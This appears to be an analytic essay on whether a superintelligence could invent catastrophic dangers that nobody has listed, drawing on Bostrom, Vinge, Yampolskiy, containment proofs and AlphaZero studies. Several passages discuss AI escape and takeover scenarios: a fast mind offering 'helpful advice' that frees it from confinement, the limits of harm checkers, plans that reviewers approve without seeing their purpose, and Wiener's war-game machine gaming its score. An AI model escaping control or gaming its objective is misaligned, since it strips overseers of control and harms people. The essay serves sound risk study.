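# Dangers a superintelligence might invent, and how to plan for what nobody can foresee

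## The argument and the terms it uses

Discussions of danger from advanced artificial intelligence usually begin with scenarios already described, such as an engineered virus, an attack on the power grid, or a machine that evades shutdown. A separate argument is that a machine far better than people at science, engineering and strategy would probably make discoveries that people have not made, and that some of these might be new ways of doing enormous damage. Governments and AI companies would then be preparing for an incomplete list of dangers, and thinking harder beforehand would not necessarily complete it. Versions of this argument have circulated since at least 1960. Whether it should change anybody's plans depends on several claims that are easy to confuse with one another.

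### Superintelligence, catastrophe and threat models

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of superintelligence in 2014. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program does not meet this definition because it excels in only one domain. A machine that only matches a good scientist does not meet it either, however many domains it covers.

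*From AGI to ASI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), instead describes a superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. This is arguably the better comparison for undiscovered dangers. No physicist could have built the atomic bomb alone, but the Manhattan Project did. A machine more capable than any one physicist, but not more capable than the whole project, might find nothing that organised research would miss. Genewein and colleagues also warn against assuming that a superintelligence would be omnipotent. They write that even if AI goes far beyond human level, nobody can be certain that it will cure ageing or rearrange matter at will with nanobots. The same caution applies to claims about the weapons it might invent.

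"Catastrophe" here means harm on a global scale that kills a large part of humanity, with extinction as the most extreme case. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, grades a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects each of them) and its probability. Thinning of the ozone layer is global in scope but endurable, since people can recover from it or cope with it. An existential risk is global and terminal, which means the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The argument about undiscovered dangers does not depend on the risk being existential.

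A threat model describes who or what could cause a given harm, and by what route. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) divides a threat model into a hazard, an event and a consequence. In its model of a sudden loss of control to a single AI, the hazard is an AI with superintelligent capabilities, the event is that the AI creates bioweapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. The paper also observes that people who worry about sudden loss of control write few such models. They concentrate on preventing superintelligence or on aligning it, which means giving it goals that fit human ones. When a danger is unforeseen, somebody may be able to name the hazard and the consequence but have no idea what the event would be.

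### Known odds, unknown odds and no entry at all

Planners can use estimates of how often some dangers occur. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least a kilometre across strikes the Earth about once every half a million years. There was no comparable record for nuclear war between the superpowers, and estimates of its probability differed. President Kennedy reportedly at one point put the chance between one in three and even, while the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said the war was absolutely certain.

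For such cases, Bostrom recommends using the best current subjective estimate. He concludes that an outcome can be a risk even if we later learn it was impossible. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but the test still carried a risk in the sense that matters for decisions, because nobody could rule the outcome out at the time.

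Nobody can estimate the probability of a danger that nobody has thought of. Before anyone knew of viruses, for example, no general could have estimated the chance of an attack with an engineered one. Philosophers and economists call this condition unawareness and have built formal theories of it. Weighing the known possibilities more carefully can reduce ordinary uncertainty, but not unawareness.

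*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the sceptic Fearon, who asks how anyone can "constructively define" a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, lies beyond present conception. The paper replies that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and gives the example of the virus, which medicine came to understand late and weapons programmes later made into a real danger. This answers anyone who treats an inability to imagine a danger as evidence that the danger is small. But it gives no reason to think the danger is large, and one well-chosen example cannot show how often unimagined things turn out to be deadly.

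### Four premises and a conclusion

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many ways of causing a catastrophe remain undiscovered.
2. A superintelligence could find some of them.
3. Humans cannot list those ways beforehand.
4. The machine or its users could build and use some of what it finds, with catastrophic results.

Conclusion: a plan that covers only listed threats understates the danger.

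The argument holds only if at least one danger is undiscovered by people, discoverable by a superintelligence, missing from human lists, and practicable. It is not enough for some dangers to meet one condition and some to meet another. For example, if a superintelligence could find ten undiscovered dangers, and ten undiscovered dangers are practicable, the conclusion does not follow when no danger is in both groups.

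Given that, the conclusion is a matter of arithmetic. Bostrom describes a "direct" way of estimating humanity's prospects, which is to give each specific failure a probability, add the probabilities up and subtract the total from one. Let L be the event that a listed danger causes a catastrophe, and U the event that an unlisted one does. Then

P(L or U) = P(L) + P(U and not L).

A planner who works from the list alone counts only the first term on the right, so the resulting figure is too low whenever the second term, the unforeseen part, is above zero. The four premises give reason to think it is above zero, but they do not determine its size. If it were one in a billion, the conclusion would be true but no sensible policy would change, so basing a decision on the argument also requires some estimate of how large the unforeseen part is.

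The premise that humans cannot list the dangers plays a different role from the other three. If it were false, the machine could still find something terrible and somebody could still build it, but people would have had the chance to prepare for that particular danger. The premise has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker reading, people have not thought of the danger in the time available, but would understand it at once if somebody explained it. On the stronger reading, they would fail to see how it could work even with the plan in front of them. The weaker reading is enough for the conclusion and is much easier to defend.

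Many people who worry about superintelligence hold beliefs that go beyond the four premises. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that they think it impossible to predict precisely what an escaped superintelligence would do, yet tend to forecast an outcome incompatible with human life. Being unsure of the actions but sure of the result is called Vingean uncertainty. It needs its own defence, because the premises cover only what could happen.

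The four premises also cover only the dangers of superintelligence. A mind that can find undiscovered weapons may also be able to find defences nobody has discovered. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that an aligned superintelligence could help counter new bioweapons and other emerging dangers. A reader who agrees can accept all four premises and still think the machine would make the world safer on balance, but would have no grounds for treating the list as complete.

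### Three routes to harm

An invention could lead to harm in three ways: the machine may use it, people may use it, or it may do damage that no one intended. The premises apply differently to each.

In the first route, a system acts on its own discovery. In Bostrom's example from 2002, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. All four premises apply. This route also assumes that the system's goals lead it to do harm and that it can act in the world, through laboratories, machines or human helpers. The system need not want anyone dead. Similarly, the single-AI model in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* requires competence at making and executing plans but no intention to cause a catastrophe. Because no human has to understand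 the invention for the system to use it, this is the route on which the stronger reading of the listing premise could matter.

When people use what the machine invents for them, the argument needs no assumption about the machine's goals, because even a perfectly obedient system could supply a dangerous invention. The top entry in Bostrom's ranking of sudden disasters is an example, in which a malicious person releases self-replicating nanobots. All four premises still apply, but the one about building is harder to satisfy, since the people who want the invention must have the means to build it and understand the instructions well enough to follow them. The danger must therefore be one that people failed to think of but can use once they have it.

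An accident requires less of the machine, which has to find the dangerous thing but need not recognize the danger. Bostrom cites Australian researchers who tried to design a contraceptive virus for mice, as a form of pest control, and instead created a modified mousepox that killed every infected mouse and half of those that had been vaccinated. Nobody set out to build a weapon, so the premise about building requires only that somebody would make the thing for an innocent reason. The premise about listing, however, has to cover the machine as well as the humans. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of superintelligence, because a mind that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain should also be better at foreseeing side effects. Accidents therefore seem likelier with systems that invent brilliantly but foresee poorly, or with users who ignore a warning or cannot check what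 they receive. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), on AI in scientific research, raises the last of these concerns in discussing what may follow if scientific knowledge comes from systems whose goals and reasoning people only partly understand.

In practice, these routes overlap. Bostrom notes that engineers could in principle make a dangerous technology very safe, but that military competition may push states to deploy it in a form prone to accidents, as it did with nuclear arsenals on hair-trigger alert. The routes should still be distinguished, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A system with good goals can still make an honest mistake, and its goals protect against a malicious user only if they include refusing to help him.

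### From Wiener's checkers machine to Bostrom's catch-all

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised the more specific worry about machines using strategies that nobody foresaw. He argued against the common view that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that studied past games to adjust how it weighted the factors in a position. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it, with tactics that might be "quite unforeseen".

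Wiener's fear was mainly about speed. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine, but they could do so only after it had finished its task, too late to intervene. He imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for scoring the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. He offered evidence that machines find what their makers did not foresee and a reason why people might not catch up in time, but he did not claim that people would be unable to understand the machine's ideas.

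The British statistician I. J. Good added an account of how the gap could widen. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what he called an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) asked of the later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He was asking about the design of minds, and later writers extended the point to weapons. He did not see the prospect as a reason to hold back, and the paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

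Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, made the difficulty of prediction central to his argument. Vernor Vinge was a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and Vinge (2005) traces the idea to an opinion piece he published in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In the 1993 essay, written for a NASA symposium, he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded". He wrote that fellow novelists who tried to work out in detail what technology might do "felt an opaque wall across the future", because even their most careful extrapolations now led to something unknowable in the near future.

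This is thin evidence. A novelist has to imagine an entire world, while a planner may need only one more item on a list, so a wall that stops novelists may not stop planners. Vinge's distinction between "weakly" and "strongly" superhuman minds is more useful for the argument. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-like mind that runs very fast. Vinge thought even this mind would defeat confinement, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that also set the prisoner free. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years of the dog's time, would ever arrive at a human insight. People facing a weakly superhuman mind would be short of time, as they were in Wiener's account, but those facing a strongly superhuman one might never complete the list however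 much time they had, though an analogy with dogs can only suggest this.

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts existential risks into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (humanity survives but never reaches its potential), shrieks (an advanced civilisation realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable) and whimpers (an advanced civilisation slowly loses what people value). Each category includes an item called "Something unforeseen", which comes last in every category except bangs. Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability, though he did not firmly assert the order, and placed "Something unforeseen" seventh of eleven, below badly programmed superintelligence and above natural pandemics and asteroids.

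His reason is that it would be foolish to feel confident that people have already imagined every significant risk, since future science may reveal "novel ways of destroying the world". He left solar flares, supernovae and supervolcanoes off the list because they seemed too improbable, and he says they do not belong under "Something unforeseen" because people have foreseen them. In a passage on physics experiments, he adds that scientists discover strange phenomena all the time, so even if every physics disaster anyone has described is impossible, they may yet discover a more realistic one.

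That reason concerns scientific progress in general and doesn't mention superintelligence. It therefore supports the premise that many dangers remain undiscovered, but not the premise that a machine would find them. Bostrom comes closest to connecting the two premises in a scenario where a human mind copied into a computer improves itself until it can "rapidly invent new technologies". More recent lists keep the catch-all. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists ten "grand challenges" that very fast AI progress would bring, with "Highly destructive technologies" second and "Unknown unknowns" as a separate entry at the end.

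## What can be predicted about a more capable mind, and what cannot

Bostrom's entry for "something unforeseen" allows for dangers missing from the list, but leaves open whether people could find them by thinking harder about what a superintelligence might do. Some writers believe people could not, and have appealed to chess, a short logical proof and a theorem from computer science. Each of these sets a real limit on prediction, but none is broad enough to show that humans cannot list the dangers beforehand. A better argument for that claim is how much people in the past did not know.

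### The result and the next move

Chess federations rate players with the Elo system, which turns the difference between two ratings into a forecast. A win is worth one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. The weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)),

where the gap is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. For a gap of 800 points this comes to 1/(1 + 100), or about 0.01. Over a hundred games the weaker player can expect about one point in all, perhaps from two draws. Anyone who knows the ratings can forecast the match with confidence, even the player who is about to lose it. Yet that player cannot reliably name the opponent's next move.

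According to *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, anyone who knew exactly where IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A person who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore cannot know exactly where it will move, at least without a machine's help. As an opponent gets stronger, people become less sure of its next move and more sure of the result, which is called Vingean uncertainty.

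It seems odd that someone could predict who will win a game without predicting the moves, because the result follows from the moves. Suppose an amateur assigns a probability to every move that a strong chess program might make, and a second program picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The amateur's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the amateur expects to lose to the strong program and do far better against the random one. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, explains this by noting that people know the rules of chess without knowing everything that follows from them. When a much stronger player makes a surprising move, it is probably because the weaker player has missed a consequence of the rules.

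We can be confident about the result only if we know what the opponent wants. If a parent is letting a child win, the Elo formula gives the wrong answer, and extra skill only helps the parent lose more convincingly. Similarly, If Anyone Builds It says that smarter AIs will more predictably reach "whatever destination they were steering toward", but a person who doesn't know the destination learns only that the system will probably get there.

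Chess begins from a balanced position, so skill can decide the game. Even a brilliant player cannot win with only a king. Elo forecasts also rest on a long record of games, but nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity. The chess example provides no evidence about an escaped superintelligence's goals, or about how far its skill could make up for whatever humans control at the start. People who forecast that it would end human life therefore need separate evidence about both.

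Some of a capable agent's behavior can be predicted even when its goal is unknown. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes an example from Arbital about people who find a giant alien machine. They could tell from its metal pipes and superconducting cables that somebody had designed it to move energy efficiently, even if they did not know what the energy was for. Energy is useful for almost any purpose, so a capable agent with unfamiliar goals would probably still want it. The hypothesis that very different goals lead to similar intermediate aims is called instrumental convergence. It helps to predict what a superintelligence might compete with people for, but not what it might invent to win.

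Chess has another shortcoming as evidence about whether people can list the options open to a more capable mind. An amateur who cannot predict a stronger player's next move can still write down every legal move, usually a few dozen, and the stronger player's choice will be among them. This is ordinary uncertainty about known options, whereas unawareness would mean that the list omitted the winning move. Outside chess, nobody has a rulebook that lists the options, so people could well be unaware of some of them. But that would be due to how the world is rather than how strong the opponent is, so it needs its own evidence.

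### Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to prove in five steps that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of any superintelligence, even if its final goals are known.

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
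3. A person who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof works only if the person is supposed to predict every decision. Somebody who predicts only some of them cannot make all the same decisions, so no contradiction follows. The proof therefore doesn't show that people would be generally ignorant of what a superintelligence will decide. It is compatible with their correctly predicting ninety-nine decisions in a hundred, though the one they miss could still kill them.

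Even for perfect prediction, the argument doesn't justify the step from making the same decisions to being equally smart. A reader commented on Arbital that a person could, given an unfeasible amount of time, work out Deep Blue's exact moves by doing all its calculations with pencil and paper. Few people would call that person Deep Blue's equal at chess. Someone running a second copy of the program could get the moves much sooner without understanding chess at all. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such proofs, marks this one as not fully rigorous and puts a question mark against its definition of "superhuman".

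The proof also ignores the difficulty of the task. If someone asks a superintelligence to add two and two, anyone can predict its answer, provided it answers honestly. Arbital's version of the principle avoids this problem because it covers only domains too complicated for perfect play. The remaining claim is narrower and applies only to people working without machine help, in the time available, on problems where they could still do better.

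That claim has little bearing on a list of dangers, because such a list doesn't have to include decisions. An entry for "a new pathogen" covers a pathogen whose genome nobody could have predicted. People can also rule out options, or recognize that an unfamiliar plan belongs to a familiar kind of danger, without foreseeing any of the plan's steps.

Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He allows that people may predict better than chance, and he cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on computer-simulated systems whose exact outcome seems impossible to find without running every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that simpler models could still reproduce the large-scale behaviour of some of these systems without the small-scale details. Kinds of danger are similarly large-scale descriptions, but they can be too coarse to help, since a vaccine maker learns almost nothing from "a new pathogen". Yampolskiy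 concludes that AI can never be completely safe but that people can still make it safer.

### What the halting problem rules out

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) starts from better-established mathematics. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This question is called the halting problem.

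There can be no perfect harm checker, meaning one that always determines correctly whether running a given program on a given input will harm humans. Suppose somebody had one. For any program T and input I, they could write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then carries out some harmful act. The new program does harm if T stops and does none if T runs forever, so the checker would reveal whether T stops. Since T could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

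This covers arbitrary programs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world. They define containment as blocking the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise. Under that assumption and definition, no algorithm can guarantee containment in every case.

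Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied within weeks. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares the theorem with the fact that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, which does not stop anyone from proving Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, engineers reason successfully about particular programs every day, and have formally verified an entire operating system. The reply adds that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

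Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They grant that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against epidemics, poverty or climate change. This seems hasty. A machine that designs vaccines has to solve hard problems, but it does not obviously have to run every possible program. CSER concedes that complex programs can have consequences nobody predicts in practice, and regards this as a serious source of risk.

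Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a puzzle that also helps show how the two positions fit together. A busy beaver is the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it stops. No general procedure can identify busy beavers, and when the paper appeared, people knew them only for machines with fewer than five internal states. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024. With hard work, people can find the answer for one size at a time, even though no single method can find it for every size.

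Alfonseca and colleagues also accept approximate methods, whose error rate can be very small but never zero. The theorem does not rule out a checker that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless. Such a checker would also block many harmless programs, which would reduce its usefulness but not its safety.

The theorem limits people's ability to determine whether a program will ever reach a specified event. The event in the proof is a harmful act, but the proof would work just as well if the program printed a greeting instead. Because the theorem assumes that somebody has already specified the event, it doesn't address dangers that nobody has described. Those create a difficulty earlier, when somebody writes the specification. If the specification defines harm by its mechanisms, such as releasing a pathogen or disabling a power grid, the checker will miss any mechanism that isn't listed.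 A definition by result, such as many people dying, covers unlisted mechanisms, but the checker then has to trace every physical route by which a program could lead to deaths.

### Plans that people would not recognise

People may be unable to work out which option a stronger agent will choose, and they may also fail to think of that option at all. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses its title term for an agent that has more possible strategies in some domain than people can hold in mind. Superior intelligence is the classic cause, but a machine that is worse than people overall may also be uncontainable if it searches possibilities that people find hard to explore. Most anecdotes about surprising behaviour from AI programs involve such machines, so a surprise alone is not a sign of superintelligence.

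Uncontainability varies with the domain. Even a perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because the person can play perfectly too. But in Arbital's comic example, a machine that could turn its transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent would no longer be playing only tic-tac-toe. The same point applies to any attempt to list a machine's options from the rules of its task, because every game and every computer is part of a much more complicated world.

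Under strong cognitive uncontainability, people also would not recognise that the strategy works even if they saw it in advance. The standard illustration is an air conditioner. Someone in the tenth century might think of cooling a house by diverting a stream past the walls, but would see nothing in an accurate drawing of an air conditioner to suggest that the machine cools a room. The design depends on facts that nobody then knew, such as how a gas's temperature changes with its pressure and how electricity can drive a motor. Similarly, a tenth-century general who heard that bringing two lumps of a certain metal together fast enough would destroy a city could not have distinguished this true claim from false ones.

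This matters for catching dangerous inventions through human review. Reviewers can spot a danger that is merely new once they see the plan, but if the danger is strongly uncontainable, they may read the plan line by line and still approve it.

The tenth-century observer, however, lacks information that a patient teacher could supply, and switching the machine on would show what it does even faster. A plan can therefore be strongly uncontainable in this sense and still be fully understood later. Whether some plans would stay incomprehensible after any amount of teaching is a separate question.

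Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has this more extreme possibility in mind. He notes that no human can give an example of an option that humans could not have dreamed of, so he uses an analogy. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* presents the memoirs of imagined humans who serve the interests of ants.

In one memoir, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies. They end up covering much of the land with anteater farms so they can drop anteaters beside the colonies and spear them immediately. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before it dies. The ants would consider this worse than having no humans at all, but they could not have foreseen it, or even understood what an anteater farm was if the humans had tried to explain.

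In another memoir, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they may not develop a treatment for the fungus that infected it, and many colonies collapse. Conitzer also doubts that this restriction would prevent harm, because the humans might lead ants towards anteaters to enjoy the rescue. The ants would recognise each action without seeing the scheme. If he is right, a reviewer who understands every step of a machine's plan may still miss its purpose.

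The ant analogy illustrates incomprehension but gives no evidence that people would be unable to understand a superintelligence. Unlike ants, people can ask questions, keep records and build instruments, and they have used these abilities to learn about radio waves and distant galaxies, which human senses cannot detect. The step from ants to humans includes the invention of language and science. If people are already capable of explanation, a superintelligence would have no comparable step left to take.

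Conitzer considers the reply that AI will become smarter than people without going much further than they can follow. He finds it implausible that humans are already close to the highest intelligence of their kind, given how recently they appeared. He has more sympathy for the idea that language, culture and some help from AI could keep extending what people understand. But that would require that nothing important lies permanently beyond them, and he cannot see how anyone could be confident of that. He points to quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively after a century. Yet physicists calculate with quantum theory and engineers build devices that depend on it, so people can evidently recognise that something works, and plan for it, without intuitively understanding why.

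### Rich domains, known physics and a silent sky

The argument for expecting strong uncontainability starts from parts of the world that are complicated and poorly understood. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Arbital gives human psychology as the main example. It has many unknown pathways, and people often found the exploits discovered so far very surprising. But an unknown way of manipulating people would still be manipulation, which is already on most lists of dangers, so the example supports unforeseen methods more clearly than unforeseen kinds of harm.

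The other argument on this side is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what the twentieth could do, although both had human brains. Arbital asks why the present generation should be the first to know the true laws of the universe. The comparison is powerful because it is a real case of strong uncontainability, with no superior species involved. But the gap came from a thousand years of accumulated work by a great many people, including experiments that took time and materials. How much of that work a superintelligence could repeat quickly depends on physical limits as well as on thought. And since the brains were the same, nothing in the example suggests that people in the tenth century could not have learned what was known in the twentieth.

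Some domains, such as chemistry, are well understood. Chemists know the rules of their subject precisely and know how those rules arise from the behaviour of molecules, so they can be confident that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. Such knowledge rules out some dangers without anyone having to think of them one by one, but it does not reveal all the dangers that remain. Chess players know all the rules of chess and still meet moves they never considered. Similarly, a chemist can know which reactions are impossible without knowing every possible poison.

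The Fermi paradox gives a different kind of bound. The universe seems to have had plenty of time and room for other civilisations, yet people have found no sign of any. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel, the absence of visitors would be even harder to explain, which is a reason to doubt that such physics exists. Arbital calls this weak evidence. It is even weaker as evidence about the dangers a superintelligence might invent, because it bears only on abilities that would be visible from far away. If a discovery destroyed the civilisations that made it, people would also see no sign of them, so the absence of signs is no reason to think such discoveries are rare.

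Critics also raised related objections to Vinge's idea of a singularity. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson records that he invited 34 people to comment on the idea and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and the discussion continued on a mailing list for two weeks in September 1998.

Bostrom replied that he was "not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold". He expected, for example, that a superintelligence would spread into space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, he thought economic reasoning should make some of their behavior predictable. He also suggested that the people who create the first superintelligence could influence its values, and that it could then use advanced technology to arrange the world to fit those values. If so, one could predict the outcome just by guessing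 which values influential people are likely to hold at the time.

This last suggestion assumes that the creators succeed in giving the system the values they intend, which is one of the main things in dispute. Even if they do, Bostrom's method predicts only the eventual outcome. People could use it to predict that the world would end up full of whatever its rulers value, and still not foresee an invention that causes a disaster along the way. His reply therefore weakens the claim that the future beyond superintelligence is completely unpredictable, but it barely affects the listing premise.

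The physicist Michael Nielsen also thought it ridiculous to say that nobody could make useful predictions, though he accepted that they might be much less reliable than before. He proposed using the laws of physics to rule out possibilities. For a planner who cannot name the dangers, this is more useful than Bostrom's approach because it can limit what an unknown invention might do. However, it can only be as reliable as the physics, and someone relying on the tenth century's understanding of nature would have ruled out the wrong things.

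Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, softened his earlier claim, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, took this to mean that Vinge did not literally believe such a future was unknowable, and found the milder wording hard to object to. Another participant, Finney (1998), argued that even if people are as ants to such minds, they may still predict some of what those minds do, just as ants can with humans. That is probably true, but an ant that has learned to expect footsteps along a path still knows nothing about insecticide, and people who can predict some of a superintelligence's behavior might likewise fail to foresee what it invents.

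### Whether an explanation would be enough

The physicist David Deutsch offers the strongest reason to think that people could come to understand any danger. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. A general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that people have reached a similar threshold for explanation, because they can keep creating and criticising new explanations without any fixed limit. On this view, a superintelligence could be faster than people and remember more, but people could make up the difference with machines.

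The philosopher Colin McGinn defends the opposite possibility. In his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, he calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot. McGinn sees no reason why human brains, which also evolved, should have no such limits. A property that is closed to people could still be an ordinary part of nature that some other mind finds easy to grasp.

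McGinn's own example was consciousness. People know consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through the senses, and he concluded that neither source could supply the concept that links the two. This reasoning applies poorly to weapons, because an invention that kills people has to act on bodies and materials in space, which people have good concepts for. Someone could accept McGinn's argument about consciousness and still expect every practicable weapon to be understandable.

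Deutsch's position also has a gap, because it covers only what can be explained. Computers have worked out perfect play for chess endgames with up to seven pieces by exhaustive search. Some forced wins take hundreds of moves, and experts who follow them often find no idea that explains the moves. There may be no explanation shorter than the search. A danger of this sort would be consistent with all of Deutsch's claims, yet people would be unable to see why it worked.

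Such dangers may be uncommon, since nobody can search through every possible organism or machine. An inventor must instead rely on general principles or a trained sense of where to look. People can learn principles from a teacher, and researchers have begun to test whether people can also learn what a machine has picked up through training.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts in the internal representations of AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, without deciding beforehand what to look for. AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. The researchers kept only the concepts that another program could learn from examples and that were new relative to human play.

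The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, according to the study's preprint, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023). The researchers turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles and gave them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster worked through 36 to 48 puzzles, first solving some unaided, then studying AlphaZero's solutions, and finally trying new puzzles built on the same concepts.

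| Grandmaster | Correct before learning | Correct after learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, by an average of 22.5 percentage points. The individual gains are less certain. If the puzzles were spread evenly over the phases, each score is based on only 12 to 16 puzzles, and the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. The preprint also describes a case in which the learning failed. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and treat it as a proof of concept.

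Taken that way, the result is still informative, because the best human players learned something from a machine that centuries of human chess had apparently not taught them, and they learned it from examples rather than an explanation. This is evidence that at least some machine discoveries fit the weaker reading of the listing premise, in which people have not thought of something but can use it once they see it. The result cannot settle the disagreement between Deutsch and McGinn, because before showing any concepts to humans, the researchers discarded those that their student program failed to learn. Some of the discarded concepts may have been noise, but others may have been real knowledge that this method could not pass on.

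Other studies of chess programs give mixed evidence about how much of the programs' knowledge remains hidden from people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be recovered from the trained network, even though nothing in its training encouraged it to think like a person. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different program that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers of processing, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which drive its superior play. People might still be able to learn new concepts from such a program, but somebody would first have to find those concepts and work out how to teach them.

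The grandmasters had that help because researchers selected teachable ideas, prepared the puzzles and gave them time to study. If a superintelligence acts on its own discovery, people might get no lesson at all, and if they ask it for an invention, they might get instructions without the reasons. Even if Deutsch is right that people can understand whatever can be explained, they would need the explanation before somebody used the invention, and Wiener worried that human understanding would arrive too late.

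## How many dangers may still be undiscovered

A superintelligence could invent a new danger only if there is one left to find. Nobody can count undiscovered dangers, so the premise that many remain relies on indirect evidence. Most writers on the subject look at how past inventions turned out and how late people noticed their dangers. A few also give a numerical estimate of what may be left.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

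In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, or beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey, or moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. He argues that humanity could not put a black ball back, because technologies cannot be un-invented.

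His main example of luck is the atomic bomb. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, but he had no way of knowing then how hard a bomb would be to make. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. If a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough, any capable science student could soon have learned how to make one, and Bostrom thinks that many cities would have been destroyed.

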